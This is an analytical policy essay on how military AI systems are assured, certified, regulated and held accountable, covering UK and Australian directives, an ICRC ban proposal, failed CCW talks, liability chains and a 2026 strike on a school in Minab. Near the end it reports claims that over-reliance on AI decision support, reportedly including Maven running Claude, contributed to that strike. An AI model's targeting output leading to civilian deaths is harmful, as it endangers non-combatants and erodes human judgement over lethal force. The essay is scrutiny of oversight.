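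The British directive is more detailed. Its most useful provision bars staff from adopting AI when there is too much assurance risk, the ministry's term for the risk that the checking itself is inadequate. But the directive also lets staff tailor requirements that an AI system cannot meet, as long as they assess and manage the added risk. That is reasonable for an office tool, but a determined programme manager could use it to loosen the requirements for a weapon considerably.

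*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, by authors from the US Department of Defense, the research organisation MITRE and Johns Hopkins University, starts with claims about the system. Developers of the artillery aid might claim that no more than one mark in 50 is wrong in open country by day. They then build an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that the claim is true. This makes it easier to see which claims a change affects. For example, a claim about open country no longer applies when the aid is moved into a town. Reassessment follows at regular intervals, after major changes and when someone identifies an unanticipated risk.

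| Source | Legal force | Who accepts the risk | When a system must stop | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Department of Defence | Article 36 is binding law; the rest is departmental policy | The Accountable Officer | When its use would be unlawful; no separate safety limit | In scope |
| UK Ministry of Defence | Internal directive: "must" is compulsory, "should" is advice | Risk owners, with approval rising as high as ministers | When ethical risks are unacceptable | In scope |
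| *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* | Proposal | Stakeholders whom each programme identifies | No fixed limit; a system is not assured until they accept the case | In its definition of lifecycle |
| Assaad and Dorsey | Proposal, built around existing legal duties | Not specified | When it cannot support lawful use for its purpose | No stage for it |

### Who certifies, and how safe is safe enough?

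In the Australian and British policies, the defence ministry sets the rules, buys the system and decides whether it is safe enough, whereas an airline does not certify its own aircraft. The American proposal lets each organisation choose the approver. Australia's policy lists outside bodies that oversee Defence, including parliamentary committees, the Auditor-General and an inspector-general for the intelligence agencies, but it gives none of them the job of certifying a weapon.

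The AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* points out that legislatures and civil society have not agreed on how much risk is acceptable either, which breaks with long-established norms. Companies have partly filled the gap with their own "red lines". Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, call these a remarkably low bar because they focus on extreme cases. Assaad's papers do not provide a risk threshold, although a certifier could hardly work without one.

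The UK Ministry of Defence suggests that staff may be able to argue that an AI system is no riskier than the person or older system it replaces. This benchmark is sensible for planning a lorry's route but can mislead in targeting. An analyst who proposes ten targets a week and gets one in 20 wrong produces one bad target a fortnight. Software with the same error rate that proposes 500 a week produces 25 bad targets a week. Any threshold for a targeting aid should therefore limit the expected number of errors as well as the error rate.

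### Adversaries, secrecy and urgency

A military AI system faces an enemy who looks for the conditions in which it fails and then creates them, whereas airworthiness engineers mostly deal with weather, wear and honest mistakes. If enemy gunners find a netting pattern that hides their guns from the artillery aid, the aid's measured success rate may collapse within days. The British directive requires staff to analyse such threats, and the American paper calls for rigorous red-teaming, with testers playing the enemy. Assaad says little about deliberate deception in her lifecycle papers, though she and Williams recommend including security.

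Secrecy makes it harder for militaries to learn from accidents the way aviation does. Crash investigators publish their findings so that every airline can use them, but an army that published its targeting aid's weaknesses would help the enemy. Inspectors with security clearances could still examine the system and its failures, though the public would have to trust their findings.

The Royal Navy has a better answer to urgency than Assaad's papers do. *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, describes the Navy's duty holders, who may approve departures from safety rules for military gain. The graver the risk to life, the more senior the duty holder must be. In an emergency, a commanding officer may deliberately break a rule without approval but is then accountable for it, so the rule stays in place during a war. Assaad and her co-authors reject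 speed as an excuse for skipping safety work but offer no comparable emergency procedure.

Spayne and colleagues, however, doubt that the existing arrangement can handle AI. One naval body certifies that equipment is safe to operate and another trains crews to operate it safely, but neither is equipped to judge a model's training data. They propose a further kind of assurance, that a system is "safe to operate itself safely", and expect some systems will never get it. When they wrote the paper, they were still checking their assurance model in interviews with officers, engineers and developers.

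### When nobody can run a realistic test

Experts could learn a lot about the AI war adviser that Assaad and Williams imagine, even without a realistic test. They could trace where its data came from, feed it planted errors, and check that the leader has other sources of advice. But they could not find out how often its advice would be right in a real crisis.

The outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. In aviation, the applicant has to show that the aircraft is safe, so it isn't certified if evidence is missing. The British rule on assurance risk takes a similar approach. Assaad and Williams allow experts to refuse but do not say that missing evidence should lead to refusal. They should have said that their imagined war adviser would fail by aviation's standard.

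Parts of the adviser could still be approved even if the whole is refused. GCSP's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026), from a security policy centre in Geneva, argues for rigorous testing and governance of AI in weapons rather than outright bans, but calls generative AI highly unsuitable for them. A missile-launch detector is much easier to approve than software that recommends a war, because engineers can test it on recordings of past launches and on real test launches before any leader relies on it.

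## Which capabilities should be regulated, and who answers for the harm they cause?

In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) want governments to regulate autonomous capabilities one at a time instead of treating autonomous weapons as a class. Their starting point is that capabilities within the same system, such as a missile-launch detector and software that recommends going to war, can need very different rules. Ariel Conn leads an IEEE SA research group on autonomy and AI in defence, and Catherine Tessier is a research director at ONERA, a French research centre.

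### Is an autonomous weapon a kind of weapon?

Governments usually classify weapons by munition (nuclear or conventional), by delivery system (a bullet from a gun, a bomb from a plane) or by purpose (shooting down aircraft). Autonomy fits none of these because engineers can add it to almost any weapon, and most modern weapons already have some. Conn and colleagues also doubt that anyone can say at what point a weapon with many autonomous functions stops being under human control.

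Autonomy is also a poor guide to danger. Few people object to a robot that plans its own path, but many object to one that picks out people by their faces. Anti-personnel mines are dangerous even though they contain no AI. A decision-support system may fall outside a treaty on autonomous weapons because a person still approves each strike, but using it may greatly increase civilian deaths.

The point about decision support is strong, but the argument about classes is weaker because states have already banned a weapon based on how it is triggered. The 1997 mine ban treaty covers mines designed to explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person, whatever explosive they contain. States could define autonomous weapons by their trigger too.

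### Two databases

Conn and colleagues propose a public international database of capabilities, which governments would support and developers would help to update. Each entry would list the capability, its intended uses, the types of programming behind it and its known risks. The developers of each defence system would also keep a longer, usually confidential file on each of its autonomous capabilities, covering eleven categories. They would update the file when the intended use changed, as happened with Maven.

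Their worked example is facial recognition. The public entry separates a weapon that fires only at one particular person, a loitering munition that looks for a person in a public place, and a system that targets everyone with some characteristic, such as wearing glasses. The confidential file for a weapon that recognises people would look roughly like this:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Capability | Automated targeting by face, posture or behaviour |
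| 2. Intended uses | Targeting people by their faces, characteristics or movements |
| 3. Types of programming | Machine learning, with reference data from intelligence or social networks |
| 4. Known and anticipated risks | Attacks without human validation; false matches; a dictator using it on citizens |
| 5. Internal components | Cameras, radars, microphones, recognition software |
| 6. External components | Cloud storage, computing infrastructure, networked sensors |
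| 7. Design, research and development | Does the training data cover enough different people? Why target people and not facilities? |
| 8. Procurement and manufacturing | Late changes to requirements may create vulnerabilities |
| 9. TEVV | Can it tell that someone is wounded or surrendering? Does a disguise fool it? |
| 10. Human training | Will an operator who has doubts overrule a clear result? |
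| 11. Tactical deployment | Has the situation changed since a person made the decision? |

One of the testing questions is what a recognition rate of 96 per cent means exactly. Suppose a camera scans 10,000 people in a market for one wanted man, and the software is right about each face 96 per cent of the time. It will wrongly match about 400 people, so even if it finds him, only about one alert in 400 is correct. (The market is invented.)

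The file, like Assaad and Hepworth's lifecycle, sets no minimum standard, so a developer could record in it that the weapon cannot recognise a surrender and still deliver the weapon.

### The case for banning some of them

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding limits on autonomous weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person activates it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, so a missile that only steers itself does not count. Like Conn and colleagues, the ICRC singles out particular functions.

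It singles out these functions because the user of such a weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. The commander therefore has to judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. That is feasible for a ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles on an empty sea, but close to impossible for a drone that spends six hours searching for vehicles to attack in a town.

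The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It would restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale, keep them away from civilians, and require effective human supervision. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would allow attacks only on military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other targets may no longer be military when the weapon reaches them, such as a bus that carried soldiers in the morning but is full of civilians by the afternoon.

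Conn and colleagues would require a thorough file on the face-recognising weapon, while the ICRC would prohibit the weapon however good the file was. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. Prohibition is the better rule here because nobody yet has a good answer to the file's question about surrender.

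But the ICRC's position paper does not cover decision-support systems, the omission Conn and colleagues warned about. Gault (2026) reports in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* that Laurent Gisel, an ICRC lawyer, wants limits on decision-support systems that remove people from choosing and striking targets. The ICRC's proposed treaty clauses would not set these limits.

### What happened in Geneva

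In November 2026, states met at the UN in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which they had discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, had counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed opening negotiations.

They did not succeed. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules. The CCW works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision.

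Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that at about two in the morning on the last night, the text still contained the phrases "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three. The conference then adopted the weaker text by consensus. Løvold, who writes for Lex International, which campaigns for new rules, also blames the United States, but describes only Russian objections to the two o'clock text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty.

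The talks matter for Assaad's argument about testing as well as for bans. The July draft that the ICRC was defending included duties to test these weapons in realistic and variable conditions and to ensure they identify and select targets reliably. Those duties would have brought part of TEVV into a treaty. Løvold says the expert group had already greatly weakened its report by September.

### Could a register support a ban?

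Blanchard complains in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that policymakers are stuck on whether to have a treaty at all. A register and a ban would work well together. A ban on unpredictable weapons is hard to apply without evidence of how each weapon behaves, and the confidential files would contain some of that evidence. The register would also cover decision support, which the ban would miss, and countries could start a register without Russia's agreement.

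Enforcement is the weak part of the proposal. Conn and colleagues do not say who would check an entry or punish a false one, and developers would write the files on their own products. The chemical weapons treaty has international inspectors to check what states declare, but inspectors can count drums of nerve agent. An army could turn a tank-hunting drone into a people-hunting one by loading new software after they leave. (The comparison is not from the policy note.)

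For now, the only plausible enforcer is the defence ministry buying the system. It could refuse to pay until the system's file was complete, and suspend the system's use if the file went out of date. That is worth doing, though the ministry would still be judging its own weapons.

### The responsibility gap

Neither database settles who answers for a wrongful death. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People are responsible for an act only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have a suitable alternative. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control. Matthias thought it unjust to blame either of them for that behaviour, which leaves nobody to blame.

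In *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (2022), published in the Cambridge Law Review in 2023, legal scholar Brendan Walker-Munro and Assaad apply the problem to human-machine teams. Blame is harder to assign in these teams because the human and the machine exchange information and so shape each other's decisions. Keeping a person involved does not rule out error. In one of their scenarios, a ship's automated defences correctly judge an approaching aircraft to be harmless, but the captain disagrees and shoots down an ally.

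Who answers for the harm also depends on whether the case is civil or criminal. In a civil case, the injured party usually sues for compensation and has to show, on the balance of probabilities, that someone breached a duty. In a criminal case, the state has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which for serious crimes usually includes proving a guilty state of mind. In both, the court looks for someone blameworthy, but a person misled by a machine may have lacked the knowledge or freedom that blame requires.

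Walker-Munro and Assaad borrow their solution from Australian road freight law. Under a chain of responsibility, everyone who deals with a shipment must make their own activities safe, so far as is reasonably practicable. A customer who demands an impossible delivery time can be liable along with the exhausted driver. After an accident, investigators check everyone in the chain for breaches of duty, which can lead to fines or, in severe cases, prison.

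For human-machine teams, the chain of responsibility runs from design, manufacture and testing through the contract and service to deployment at home and abroad. Manufacturers must provide a mandatory warning about any hazard they cannot remove. The armed force must not rely on the manufacturer's tests, and must allow only competent people to operate the system.

### The pilot and the convoy

Walker-Munro and Assaad imagine a pilot who attacks a convoy carrying refugees because the drones assisting the aircraft have classified the vehicles as legitimate targets. Nobody acted with malice, so a prosecutor who had to prove that the pilot meant to kill civilians would probably fail.

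An investigator using the chain would start much earlier and ask whether identifying vehicles was a suitable job to automate. They would check whether anyone had tested the drones on civilian convoys or only on military ones, and whether the contract stated where the drones were meant to work. They would also ask whether the air force had run its own tests and taught pilots how the drones fail.

Walker-Munro and Assaad say that a pilot who bombs a target without visually verifying it carries some of the liability, even when a programming error caused the mistake. The pilot's duty extends only to what is reasonably practicable, so if the aircraft fires from 40 kilometres away, more of the blame should fall on whoever planned an attack that the pilot could not check.

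Across her joint papers, Assaad holds that people remain responsible for a task after they hand it to a machine. With Conn and Tessier, she wants the file on each system to keep people accountable for everything the system does. With Walker-Munro, she requires that a human decision maker be able to intervene at any time, so human responsibility continues after launch. The ICRC likewise holds that commanders cannot delegate legal judgement to a machine and must allow for foreseeable changes between activation and strike.

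Walker-Munro and Assaad are not entirely consistent about this. They also write that the chain makes it irrelevant to scrutinise the human role in a decision cycle, but their own table of duties depends on that role. They suggest that a machine with general intelligence and moral agency might one day become a link in the chain, though they admit that nobody knows what penalty would mean anything to it.

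### When nobody is to blame, or everybody is

Suppose the manufacturer knew that its drones misclassified buses as troop carriers at dusk and left this out of the manual. The chain works well here, because the manufacturer breached its duty and the pilot could not have known. But suppose everyone tested, trained and checked as well as they reasonably could, and the drones failed on a mixture of tractors and old army lorries that nobody had thought to test. Nobody is liable because nobody breached a duty, so Matthias's gap is smaller but remains.

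Walker-Munro and Assaad acknowledge part of this when they mention the "state of the art" defence, which protects a manufacturer if no reasonable test could have found the defect. A government could close the rest of the gap by paying compensation without requiring proof of fault.

Accidents caused by many small shortcuts are harder to deal with. A designer, a tester and an instructor may each save a day, and each may honestly say that one day made no difference. The chain helps because organisations have duties too. If an air force could easily have trained its pilots properly and did not, it is liable, whatever any individual was thinking. But that is a safety offence, and the refugees' families may think a fine for poor training is an inadequate response to the deaths.

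Sharing a duty can also weaken it, because the tester may assume that the pilot will look while the pilot assumes that the tester has checked. Walker-Munro and Assaad reply that one person's share of responsibility does not reduce anyone else's. They quote a British judgment under which people who cause damage together can each be liable for all of it. This is a good answer about liability, but it does not ensure that anyone looks before the bomb falls. Naming one person for each task, as Assaad and Hepworth's lifecycle requires, would do more to ensure that someone does.

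Secrecy is the most serious problem, and Walker-Munro and Assaad concede that the chain has limited ability to overcome it. They look to courts with stronger powers of inquiry and judges who understand AI. They also cite *Smith v Ministry of Defence*, in which the UK Supreme Court in 2013 let claims proceed over the equipment and training of British soldiers killed in Iraq. So courts can examine decisions officials made far from the battlefield. But the soldiers' families brought those claims in their own country's courts. The refugees' families would be foreigners asking for a military's secret files, including the confidential database that might show what went wrong.

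### The school in Minab

A strike during the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026 killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

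American forces were using Maven, which Palantir supplies. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to a June report in The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

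Assaad has not applied the chain of responsibility to Minab, but the case can illustrate how an investigation along the chain would work. Investigators would start by establishing when anyone last checked what the building was and whose job it was to correct the record, rather than whether the software worked. They would also find out who received the warnings and what the recipients did next. They could see from the logs whether Maven displayed this target at all, whether it showed the age of the intelligence, and who approved the strike.

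They would also look at the pace of the strikes. Maven reportedly helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Nobody can say how long each check took without knowing how many people were checking targets, but whoever set that pace would be part of the chain.

Palantir and the unnamed officials could both be right. Software that works perfectly will still present a school as a military site if its records are years out of date, and testing the software alone would not reveal the error. If a person did approve the strike, Maven was only supporting the decision, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied.
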